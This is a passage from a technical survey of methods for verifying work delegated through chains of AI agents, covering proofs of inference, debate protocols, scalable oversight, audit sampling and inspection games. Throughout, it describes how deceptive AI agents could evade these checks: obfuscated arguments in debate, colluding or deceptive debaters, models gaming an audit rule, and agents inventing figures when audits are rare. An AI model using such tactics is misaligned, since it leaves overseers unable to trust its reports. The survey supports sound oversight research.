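The result doesn't fully cover the systems that companies use. A nested proof has to show that the checker's calculations, including its calls to the hash function, were correct. That requires the function's actual code, but in the idealised argument the function is a black box. Valiant conjectured that the standard random-oracle approach was not enough for incremental proofs, and 14 years later Hall-Andersen and Nielsen proved this under mild extra assumptions. Chiesa and colleagues therefore offer their bound as heuristic guidance for deployed hash-based systems. That guidance relies on the conjecture that attacks on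 the real system work no better than attacks on an idealised version of it.

Campanelli and colleagues show how to turn any incremental scheme that is secure at depth *d* into one that is secure at depth *d*^*ρ*, as long as *d*^*ρ* grows no faster than a polynomial. For example, a depth of 10 becomes 1,000 when *ρ* = 3, although the theorem describes how security scales and doesn't certify those particular numbers. The construction can take a scheme from constant to polynomial depth with only logarithmic overhead. They also show that a scheme that loses its normal soundness as soon as depth exceeds a constant can't be relied on to keep even a weak form of soundness at slightly greater depths.

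A principal who doubts nested proofs can ask for separate ones. With ten hand-offs, each agent would forward the proofs it received and add its own, and the principal would check all ten. This avoids the extraction problem, but the amount of checking grows in proportion to the number of hand-offs, and the principal has to see the intermediate results. That may be acceptable for a short chain.

### What it costs to prove a model's output

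Running a language model is a computation like any other. A provider can publish a commitment to its model, a short string that binds the provider to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it. The provider can then attach to each response a proof that the committed model produced it.

In one of the latest measurements, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the output of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. A proof for 4,096 tokens (word fragments) took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. A single processor core then checked the proof in 19 seconds. Across the paper's tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

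*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews other systems. The table combines its figures with Solberg's, including those from Solberg's summary of FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic. The comparison is only rough because the systems use different hardware, security levels and tests.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Size of proof | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
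| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB | A100 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 141 MB | RTX PRO 6000 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 4.6–8.3 MB | H100 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 111 | 18.8 MB | H100 |

FlashProve reaches 111 tokens per second by processing 24 stretches of text together, on a model, Maverick, that uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. By default, each proof checks only one new token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting covers a whole reply but applies a looser test. Sable checks every token of the reply, the rule for when to stop, and any random choices the model made. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times what running the model requires.

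Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proofs take so much computing to produce. AI chips are fastest at low-precision arithmetic on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while proof systems need exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. In Sable, a text of 16,384 tokens produces about 600 billion of these values. They don't all fit in the computer's memory at once, so the prover works through the model one layer at a time.

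Requiring exact results also changes what the model produces. Ordinary AI systems round their calculations in ways that vary with the hardware and with how many requests they process together, so the same input can give different outputs. Solberg therefore replaces the model with an integer version that always gives the same result. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agree on the most likely next token only 86.3% of the time. Two newer models lost no more than 1.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The proof covers only the integer version, so the provider has to use that version to answer requests.

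Based on Solberg's figures, running the model on 4,096 tokens takes about 2 seconds on the GPU. Checking the proof takes nearly ten times as long, although it uses one ordinary processor core and doesn't require the model's weights. A principal with a suitable GPU and a copy of the weights could rerun the integer model faster than it could check the proof. The proof is therefore most useful when the principal lacks a suitable GPU or the provider keeps the weights secret. Sable is unsuitable for secret weights because its proofs leak information about them. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim.

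Other methods take less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that commits to all of a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along selected paths. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but a deviation elsewhere in the computation can go undetected. Secure hardware can certify which program it runs with little extra computation, as long as the principal trusts the manufacturer. Several providers can run the same computation and settle disagreements step by step, which works if at least one of them is honest.

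If every agent in a system used Sable, the cost of running models would rise roughly 40- to 50-fold, however long the chain of delegation. At 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving a million tokens in pieces of that size would cost about $16. Longer contexts cost more per token, and a text four times as long took 4.3 times as long to prove. The expense limits how much work a person can afford to delegate with proofs, but it doesn't by itself make the tenth hand-off cost more than the first.

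Nesting the proofs would add work at each hand-off, because every agent would also have to prove that it checked the proof it received. Solberg has built only the first part of this for Sable. Checking one proof takes about 4.2 million hash operations, and each takes 2.8 microseconds to prove, so this part would add about 12 seconds. The remaining parts would add more, but the total time added at each hand-off would stay about the same however long the chain was.

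### A proven output can still be wrong

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly swaps in a different model to save money. A proof of inference would expose the swap. In a chain of agents, it would stop a delegate from charging for a strong model while using a weak one, or from altering the model's answer before passing it on. Sable also takes the seed for the model's random choices from a value the client supplies, so a provider can't try different seeds until it gets an answer it likes.

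A proof of inference shows which model produced an output and from which input, but not that the output is true. If a model invents a sales figure for electric bicycles, the provider can still prove that the model produced that figure. A model with a hidden flaw from its training will produce flawed answers with valid proofs. Even perfect proofs of every agent's inference therefore don't change the chance that a chain of agents understands its task and does it correctly.

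Anthropic's team proved in Lean that FlashProve's protocol is sound but only tested the programs that implement it, so a bug in those programs could still let an invalid proof through.

A principal can get a stronger guarantee by building a check of the work into the compliance predicate. If the work is a program, the predicate could require that the code pass a set of tests. The final proof would then show that the code passed the tests and which model wrote it, so the principal would not have to rerun them. However, the predicate has to be something a computer can run. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical protocols no longer apply directly if a person has to judge whether the work is acceptable, because the prover cannot write down that judgement as a computation.

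## How can work be checked when correctness rests on human judgement?

Suppose a bicycle maker asks an agent to draft a supply contract of 400 clauses. The contract is acceptable only if a competent lawyer would accept every clause, and no program can decide that. The lawyer is what complexity theory calls an oracle, a source that a checker can consult for answers it cannot compute. The lawyer could check the contract by reading all 400 clauses, but that would use up much of the time that delegation was supposed to save. The problem is to check the contract while asking the lawyer about only a few clauses.

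### Why ordinary interactive proofs fail

In the last step of the sum-check protocol, the checker computes a polynomial at a random point, such as *f*(3, 4), even though the original sum used only zeros and ones. This works because the formula for *f* also gives values at other points. A lawyer's judgement has no such formula, so the lawyer can assess clause 3 or clause 4 but not a numerical blend of the two. Nobody knows how to express human judgement as a low-degree polynomial that the checker could query at any point. Chen and colleagues show that one question would be enough if the oracle had that form, at least against provers with limited computing power.

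A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold for every possible oracle. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that no such system can efficiently check every computation in the random oracle model (ROM), where the oracle's answers are random but fixed. For any length *t*, there are computations of *t* steps that a checker can't verify without asking the oracle a number of questions proportional to *t*. Exchanging more messages with the prover doesn't help, and neither does assuming that a dishonest prover has limited computing power.

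Suppose a lawyer would reject just one of a contract's 400 clauses. A dishonest agent can send the same messages it would send if every clause were acceptable, so the checker can discover the problem only by asking the lawyer about that clause. If the checker asks about ten clauses chosen at random, there is a 2.5% chance that the bad one is among them.

The theorem rules out a general method, but not methods for particular kinds of work. Human judgements follow patterns that random answers lack, and many conclusions don't depend on every answer.

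### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, extends a person's judgement with AI helpers. The person splits a question that is too hard to answer directly into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI model and combines their answers. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answer in one step. In the next round, the person works with copies of the new model, which can handle harder subquestions.

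To decide whether the contract is safe to sign, the person might ask one helper about price, another about delivery and a third about liability. In a later round, a single model would answer each of those questions as well as a person with several helpers could. After many rounds, the model approximates a large hierarchy of people who split questions and consult others below them, without anyone having to assemble those people. In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the method on small algorithmic problems, using a program in place of the person, so the experiment didn't show how well people can split real questions.

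Errors can compound from round to round. Suppose a combined answer is right only if all ten helpers are right, and each helper is independently wrong 1% of the time. The combined answer is then wrong about 10% of the time. If the new model copies this error rate, combining the work of ten copies gives a wrong answer 63% of the time in the next round.

Christiano's proposed fix, reliability amplification, puts each subquestion to several copies and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. With three independent copies, an error rate of 1% falls to 0.03% for each subquestion and 0.3% for the overall answer, so errors shrink from one round to the next. But if the copies start with an error rate of 5%, the overall answer is wrong 7% of the time and errors still grow. With five copies, the overall error rate falls to 1.2%. As with von Neumann's noisy gates, adding levels doesn't make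 the answer less reliable if the error rate at each level is low enough for the amount of redundancy.

A majority vote among copies of an AI helper can't correct blind spots that the copies share. It is also hard to define for open-ended answers, such as three different redrafts of a clause. And if most of the copies are deceptive, the vote will support their deception.

### Debate and the single disputed clause

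Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, a method in which two AI models defend opposing answers and a person decides which one won. Developers reward the winner in training, hoping that telling the truth will be the best strategy. One debater splits its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they continue until the dispute is small enough for the person to judge. If each round halves the disputed part of a 1,024-step argument, ten rounds reduce it to a single step.

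Adding a second debater avoids the limit set by Barbara and colleagues' theorem, because an honest opponent will point to the bad clause. Irving and colleagues proved that this works with any oracle, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption with a protocol in which an honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task takes. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task.

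Agent A drafts the contract and writes down a conclusion about each clause. For clause 212, A concludes that the price is fixed for two years. Agent B reads all 400 clauses and objects to this conclusion, because the clause lets the supplier add "reasonable transport costs". The lawyer reads clause 212, along with any earlier conclusion that A relied on, and decides whether A is right. If A is wrong, B wins the dispute and the company rejects the contract. If A is right, the company accepts the contract without asking the lawyer about the other 399 clauses.

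One judgement is enough because an argument that reaches a wrong conclusion must contain at least one wrong step. If A had relied on a mistaken definition of "price", for example, B should have objected to the definition. If every step is right, B can't win by objecting to any of them.

Lawyers don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for uncertain judgements. A states how likely a lawyer is to accept the clause, and if B objects, the company asks many lawyers. If A said 90% and only 60% accept it, B wins. The number of opinions needed grows with *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the final result is to the human answers. If the probability behind every answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result may shift by at most *K*δ. The method therefore saves human effort only if *K* is small compared with the square root of the number of steps.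 For a 400-clause contract in which every clause has to be acceptable, *K* can be as high as 400, while the square root of 400 is 20.

The constants are also impractically large. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million opinions on the disputed step, partly because it has to detect differences in probability of about 1 in 600. This number doesn't grow with the task, and the constants behind it come from a mathematical proof and may be far larger than necessary.

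Human effort doesn't depend on delegation depth either. If ten agents in a chain had worked on the contract, the lawyer would still judge one disputed step. The written argument would be longer, so both debaters would need more computation.

The protocol needs A to give an argument whose every step a person could check, given enough time. It also needs an opponent, B, that is able and willing to expose A's mistakes. If A and B share a blind spot or work together, the human judge never learns of the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use human judgements only in training. After that, the principal trusts A's output unless B objects, so the share of mistakes caught can't be higher than the share B catches.

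### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out every step of a large piece of work may take far too long. The 2018 form of debate avoids this by expanding only the part in dispute. But as the AI researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020, a dishonest debater can make an argument that both sides know is flawed, even though neither can find the flaw.

Suppose, for example, that A claims a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. A splits the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false. But B can't tell which one without factoring the number, which is practically impossible, so B has to guess. If A splits the chosen range into ten again each round, the chance that B has chosen the range containing the factor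 every time is one in a million after six rounds. The judge then almost certainly sees a true claim about a small part of the original range, and A wins.

Doubly-efficient debate blocks this trick because it requires A to write out a check of every possible factor, which would be impossibly long. The same requirement rules out useful arguments that are too long to write in full.

### Can an estimator defeat an argument without finding the flaw?

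*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of debate that makes the opponent's job easier. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this at each level until a person judges the last claim. The prover earns points for being right about the direction of the estimator's error, and earns more when the error is larger.

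In the prime-number example, the estimator can give the main claim a probability of 0% and each of the ten subclaims 90%. These probabilities are consistent because exactly one subclaim is false and the estimator doesn't know which. The prover doesn't know either, so if it picks a subclaim at random, it will usually pick a true one, for which 90% is only 10 points too low. When the prover splits that subclaim's range into ten parts, the estimator can give each part 99%, and the error falls to 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

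Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average gain from false claims while using a bounded amount of extra computation. The price is that the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by casting slight doubt on many subclaims at once. To guarantee that an honest prover wins, the way it splits the claim has to be stable. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

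probability that the main answer changes ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose a claim rests on four true subclaims. If it needs all four, one error is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 4. If any three are enough, overturning it takes two errors, and ρ falls to 2. A contract that needs all 400 of its clauses to be acceptable has a ρ of 400 if the prover splits it directly into clauses. Now suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. Someone would have to overturn 100 of those 400 to remove the majority, so ρ is only 4.

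The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the coauthors found and corrected the error. The July 2026 version uses each subclaim's own probability of error, as described above.

Depth reduces the honest prover's guaranteed reward, which for a debate of depth *d* is at least

1 / ρ^(*d* + 1)

on average. With ρ = 2, this is 1/64 at depth 5 and 1/2,048 at depth 10. With ρ = 4, it is 1/4,096 at depth 5 and about 1 in 4 million at depth 10. As the reward shrinks, developers need more training debates before they can distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones. The number grows roughly as ρ^*d*. If the opponent instead picked among *q* subclaims at random in each round, it would grow as *q*^*d*. For a tree with a fan-out of 4, a depth of 5 and ρ = 2, these figures are 32 and 1,024.

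A wide tree would need less depth, but the estimator's computation grows with 2^(3*q*). That factor is 4,096 when *q* is 4 and about a billion when *q* is 10. Trees therefore have to be narrow, which makes them deeper for the same amount of work. Training takes more resources as depth increases, but each debate still ends with one claim for a person to judge.

If every workable split is unstable, the protocol rejects correct work, which is a safer mistake than accepting false work. This is likely in mathematics, where one false lemma can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for less precise ones. Their guarantees hold on average across questions, not for every question, and they haven't yet shown that training real models would produce such an estimator.

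### Can one prover be enough?

Chen and colleagues remove the second debater, and with it the assumption that one debater is honest. But they restrict the work to ε-robust computations, whose results stay the same even if up to a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 customer comments and reports that most of them complain about the bicycle's battery. Whether a comment is a complaint about the battery is a matter of human judgement. If 70% of them are, almost 20% of the judgements (an ε of about 0.2) could be wrong without changing the result.

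The agent first commits to a list of all its questions and answers, so that it can't change them later. It then gives an ordinary proof that the reported result follows from that list. The checker picks entries at random and asks a person whether the answers are right. If the reported result is false, more than a share ε of the answers must be wrong, because a smaller share of errors would not have changed the result. Each question therefore has more than an ε chance of exposing the agent. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε questions, which is 10 here, so a false result passes less than 14% of the time. Thirty questions would reduce this to about 0.1%. These numbers would be the same for 10 million comments.

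Depth matters when later questions depend on earlier answers. A person might first judge whether a comment is about the battery, then whether it is about range or charging, and then how serious the complaint is. The checker has to establish both that each question was the right one to ask and that its answer was right. In the protocol that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power, the checker works back through the levels one at a time. With *d* levels, it needs about *d*/ε human answers, ignoring slowly growing factors. With a cryptographic commitment to the whole list, it needs only about 1/ε, but the guarantee then holds only against provers with limited computing power.

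For ε = 0.2 and ten levels, these formulas give about 50 and 5. In the worse case, human effort grows in proportion to depth, so doubling the budget doubles the depth a checker can handle. Each level takes about as much effort as the one before, which corresponds to *g* = 1 in the budget formula.

These levels match delegation depth if every hand-off depends on a judgement made at the previous hand-off, but the two can differ. One agent can ask a long series of dependent questions at depth 0, and a chain of ten agents may involve no human judgement until the end.

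#### How realistic is robustness?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn isn't very meaningful. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

That doesn't work for the contract. With one lawyer per clause, a single wrong answer can hide a bad clause, so the contract isn't robust at all. If five lawyers judge each clause, there are 2,000 answers, but three wrong answers about the same clause can still change the result. The contract therefore tolerates only 2 errors in 2,000, and 1/ε is 1,000. A principal would need fewer answers if one lawyer read all 400 clauses. Repetition protects each clause against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest agent can put all its false answers on one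 clause.

If only 49% of the customer comments are complaints, an agent can report a majority by giving false answers for just over 1% of them, and a small sample will probably miss those. The checker has to know in advance that the true share isn't close to half, which may be part of what it is trying to find out. Robustness is plausible for averages and clear majorities, but not for work that a single fault can spoil. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust.

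### Saved states and signed judgements

A checker that controls the computer running an AI model can save the model's state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to replace the cryptographic commitment. After the prover has settled on its list of answers, the checker saves the prover's state. It then asks about one entry, restores the saved state and asks about another. The restored prover has no record of the earlier questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them. The method needs about 1/ε human answers whatever the depth, and its guarantee holds even against provers with unlimited computing power.

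Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on pictures of handwritten digits. In place of a person, they used a small image classifier that uses only six pixels at a time and identifies the digit correctly 59% of the time. The task was to check a majority vote over many of these glimpses of one picture. As the number of glimpses rose from 256 to 67 million, the checker's typical number of questions stayed between 74 and 80, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. On the largest task, the prover took about 60 times as long as the vote, mainly because the vote used stored answers that took almost no time to look up. The typical ε was about 0.3, and they had chosen pictures with clear majorities. The test therefore shows that a robust task can be checked with few questions, but it doesn't measure how often real tasks are robust.

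The guarantee fails if a dishonest prover can store information somewhere that the checker doesn't restore. This is a serious difficulty in a chain of agents, because the prover's delegates may remember the earlier questions. The checker would have to save and restore the whole tree of agents below it, which it can't do when some of them belong to another company.

Signatures can also remove the need for both debate and robustness. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a scheme in which the oracle signs every answer it gives. The prover collects the signed answers and produces a short proof that they lead to the claimed result. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, this works for every computation that consults an oracle, and the proof can keep the underlying data secret. The checker has to trust the signer to sign only genuine judgements and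 to keep the signing key safe.

A lawyer would still have to judge all 400 clauses of the contract once. Signatures then let every principal further up the chain rely on those judgements without asking again, so human effort doesn't grow as the chain gets longer.

### How often can a weaker model vouch for a stronger one?

A person may be unable to judge a very capable AI model even with these methods. One proposal is to let a trusted but weaker model oversee a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would succeed.

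They use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has a rating of *G* at a particular oversight task and the model it oversees has a rating of *H*, the overseer succeeds with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a disadvantage of 400 points gives 9%. Every step has to succeed, so the probability for *n* steps is the product

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_*n*

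Two gaps describe the problem. The general gap is the difference in overall ability between the first overseer and the final model. The domain gap is the difference between the final model's skill at evading oversight and the first overseer's skill at providing it. In the simplest case, one extra point of general ability adds one point to both skills, so both slopes are 1. If the steps are equally spaced, the probability of success is then

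(1 + 10^((domain gap − general gap + general gap/*n*)/400))^(−*n*)

The table gives the results for a general gap of 500 and a domain gap of 300.

| Steps | Overseer's disadvantage at each step | Success at each step | Success at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 points | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 points | 61% | 14% |

The process works best with two steps. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail, and beyond two steps the added risk outweighs the benefit. Even with two steps, the process fails more than four times in five.

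The success rate depends much more on the task than on the number of steps. If the domain gap were −300, which favours the first overseer, one step would succeed 85% of the time and three steps, the best number, would succeed 93% of the time. With a general gap of 500 and slopes of 1, the best number stays at about three however strongly the task favours the overseer. If the domain gap is at least as large as the general gap, adding steps lowers the success rate. To succeed 90% of the time overall, the overseer needs an advantage of about 380 points in a single step, or about 510 points at each of two steps.

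Engels and colleagues also measured the two skills in four games. For a general gap of 400 points, they estimate the following success rates with the best number of steps.

| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, a code-review game | 10.0% |
| Wargames, a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, which makes the figure for debate less encouraging. A better sign is that judges improved as their general ability rose, while debaters' success at misleading them stayed about the same as theirs rose. But in Backdoor Code, general ability helped the overseen models more than the overseers.

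Engels and colleagues ran only single-step games, between February and April 2025, and calculated these success rates for several steps from the fitted ratings. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o, so the estimates for a gap of 400 points also assume that the trends continue beyond the tested range. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but if an overseer wrongly approves a deceptive model, that model then judges the next one.

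All of these models are far behind those of late 2026, which may be better at both overseeing other models and evading oversight. The *TASTE* test of research proposals used much newer models, but it didn't measure whether a weaker model can oversee a stronger one that is trying to mislead it.

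## How much can be saved by checking only a sample?

A principal that receives thousands of similar pieces of work can check a few at random and draw a conclusion about the rest. Financial auditors work this way because examining every transaction is rarely worth the time. Their standards cover how to choose the items, how many to check and what to do when one is wrong.

### How auditors use a sample

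In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for audit sampling in *AS 2315*. The international counterpart is ISA 530, which IAASA publishes in an Irish edition, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022). The population is the full set of items the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. The tolerable rate is the highest error rate the auditor will accept in that population. Sampling risk is the risk that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than checking every item would.

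The choice of population determines which errors a sample can reveal. As the PCAOB points out, sampling a company's records can't reveal items that were left out. Likewise, checking a sample of the competitors listed in the bicycle report would not show that an important one was missing. To find omissions, the principal has to sample from another source, such as a trade directory.

When auditors find an error in a sample, IAASA requires them to investigate its nature and cause. It notes that errors may share a feature, such as a location or a period of time, and the auditor can then examine every item with that feature. The auditor may dismiss an error as a one-off only in extremely rare cases, after extra work to show that the rest of the population is unaffected. If the error turns out to be fraud, the PCAOB expects the auditor to consider its wider implications.

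For errors in amounts of money, the auditor also projects the result onto the whole population. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatements. The sample is one-twentieth of the items, so the projected total is $60,000. If this is more than the auditor can tolerate, the auditor can, for example, check a larger sample, use a different test, or ask the company's managers to find and correct the errors.

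### How many items are enough?

Suppose a share *e* of the items is faulty. The chance that *n* randomly chosen items are all correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. To rule out an error rate of *e* or more, the principal needs a sample large enough that a clean result would be unlikely at that rate. This gives

*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − *e*)

rounded up to a whole number. At 95% confidence, 59 clean items rule out an error rate above 5%, and 299 rule out a rate above 1%. A handy approximation is 3/*e*. The PCAOB gives a matching example, in which an auditor with a tolerable rate of 5% finds no errors in 60 items and may conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low. With two or more errors, the auditor may conclude that it is too high.

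The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so a principal needs 59 clean items whether the delegate produced 10,000 or 10 million. For 10,000 items, checking the sample takes 0.6% of the effort of checking them all. The saving shrinks only for small populations. In a batch of 100, the principal would need to check 45 items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five faults.

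Work passes reliably only if its error rate is far below the tolerable limit. If 1% of items are faulty and the limit is 5%, a sample of 59 is clean only 55% of the time. A principal can decide in advance to accept work with one error in the sample, but it then needs to check 93 items instead of 59. Drawing fresh samples until one is clean would instead make the check less reliable, because allowing three attempts raises the chance of passing a batch in which 5% of items are faulty from 5% to 14%.

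### Sampling along a chain

The calculations for chains below are original illustrations, not taken from the auditing standards. Suppose each of a job's many similar items passes through five hand-offs, and a fault added at any hand-off spoils the item. To keep the total error rate within 5%, the principal can keep the rate at each hand-off within 1%. That requires checking 299 items per hand-off and finding no faults, or 1,495 checks in all.

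These samples give 95% confidence about each level separately, but the chance that at least one conclusion is wrong is higher across all five levels. For 95% confidence that all five meet their limits, each level needs 99% confidence. This takes 459 items per level, or 2,295 in all.

| Depth | Limit for each level | Total items, 95% confidence per level | Total items, 95% joint confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
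| 1 | 5% | 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 238 | 292 |
| 5 | 1% | 1,495 | 2,295 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 5,980 | 10,580 |

The total number of items to check grows roughly with the square of the chain's depth. Doubling the number of levels doubles the number of samples and halves the error limit for each level, so each sample has to be twice as large. At 95% confidence per level and a total error limit of 5%, a chain of depth *d* needs about 60*d*² items.

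If a principal sees the results from every level and judges them together, the number of checks it needs grows in proportion to the depth of the chain rather than its square. Suppose more than 5% of items pick up a fault somewhere in the chain, and faults at different levels are independent. If the principal checks 59 random items from each level, the chance of finding no faults at any level is less than 5%. In a chain of five levels, 295 checks without a fault are therefore enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the total error rate is at most 5%. This doesn't show that each level meets a 1% limit. The principal still needs a separate guarantee for each level if, for example, the levels belong to different companies and each has promised its own error rate.

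The larger samples also cause more good work to be rejected. If each level adds faults to only 0.1% of items, all 1,495 checks find no faults 22% of the time, compared with 74% for 295 checks.

A principal who samples only the final results needs to check 59 of them at any depth of delegation, as long as faults are still visible there. If a reviewer could recognise only one in five faulty results, a 5% error rate would look like 1%, and the principal would need to check 299. Checking a final result may also take longer than checking the work at one level, because it covers the work of the whole chain.

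Every method in this comparison needs many similar items. If a chain writes only one report, the principal has no set of reports to sample, but may be able to sample the figures in it.

### When does cheating stop paying?

So far, the delegate's behaviour has not depended on how often the principal checks, but a strategic delegate may cheat less if it expects more audits. In the essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time.

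Suppose a delegate gains *V* if the principal accepts dishonest work and loses *L* if an audit exposes it. If the probability of detection is *p*, the delegate can expect to gain (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* from cheating. This is negative when

*p* > *V* / (*V* + *L*)

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses the same condition for a language model that proposes actions, and adds a term for any difference in cost between writing a misleading report and writing an honest one.

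For example, suppose an agent gains 10 units if its invented sales figures go undetected and loses 90 if an audit exposes them. Cheating becomes unprofitable once the probability of detection exceeds 10%. If only half of invented figures can be detected by an audit, the principal has to audit more than 20% of the work. If the agent can lose only 10 units, the probability of detection has to exceed 50%, which this principal could not achieve even by auditing everything.

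A sample large enough to measure honest error may be far too small to deter cheating. If the principal checks 59 of 10,000 items, an agent that invents one figure has a 0.59% chance of having it checked. Even if a check always caught an invented figure, the penalty would have to be more than 168 times the gain to deter the agent.

Becker's model suggests auditing rarely and punishing severely. If offenders care only about their average gain, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves deterrence unchanged and reduces the cost of enforcement. However, Becker cites evidence that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in this model means they like risk. If so, rare audits with severe penalties deter them less. Severe penalties also do more harm to an honest delegate whose work is wrongly rejected.

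#### Which work should the principal audit?

A principal can save more by using the delegate's report to help decide which work to audit. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, modelled an agreement between two parties, only one of whom can see how much a project earned. The other can verify the amount, but doing so uses resources. If verification can't be random, the best contract resembles a loan. The borrower pays a fixed amount, and the lender verifies the earnings only when the borrower reports earning too little to pay.

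Townsend then showed that random verification can be better still, because it saves resources by leaving many low reports unchecked while the threat of a check keeps the borrower honest. A principal could handle an agent's computing bill the same way, by paying a fixed price for a normal task and auditing a random share of requests for more. This works because a dishonest agent would request more. This approach is less useful for judging quality, because careless and careful agents will both report that their work is good.

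Audits can also encourage dishonesty when a model's own report determines what gets tested. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied models that report how much each part of a question influenced their answer. An auditor tests a report by changing one part at a time and seeing whether the answer changes. An auditor with few tests available has reason to concentrate on the parts that the model calls important. The model can then avoid tests by calling a part unimportant, which can help its score because each test is noisy and even an accurate report loses points when tested.

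In a simulation, a perfectly rational agent reported only 63% of factors truthfully under this rule and set the rest to zero. When the audits ignored the report, the agent reported every factor truthfully. Reserving 10% of the audit budget for checks that ignored the report raised truthful reporting to about 98% without increasing the total number of checks.

### Will the auditor keep auditing?

The deterrence formula assumes that the principal carries out the audits. But if the audits work as a deterrent, nearly all of them find nothing, and the principal may be tempted to stop. Game theorists have studied this conflict since the 1960s, starting with arms control, as Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir recount in *Inspection games* (2002).

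Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the idea to two AI models, one that solves problems and one that decides whether to audit the answers. If neither has a reason to change its behaviour, then

audit rate = gain from misbehaving / (reward for good work − reward for exposed bad work)

rate of good work = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

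Suppose misbehaving gains the solver 10 units and the gap between its two rewards is 100. The auditor earns 10 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and faces no penalty for false alarms. The auditor then checks 10% of answers, and 90% of the work is good. If the solver's reward gap doubles to 200, the auditor responds by checking only 5% of answers, so the share of good work stays at 90%. To improve the work, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards. In a chain, each middle agent that decides whether to check its delegates is in the auditor's position.

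Committing to a random schedule in advance avoids this problem, but a limited supply of inspections creates another. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), an inspector has fewer inspections than time periods, and the other side can see each inspection take place. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the other side obeys the rules until the inspections run out, after which it can break them freely.

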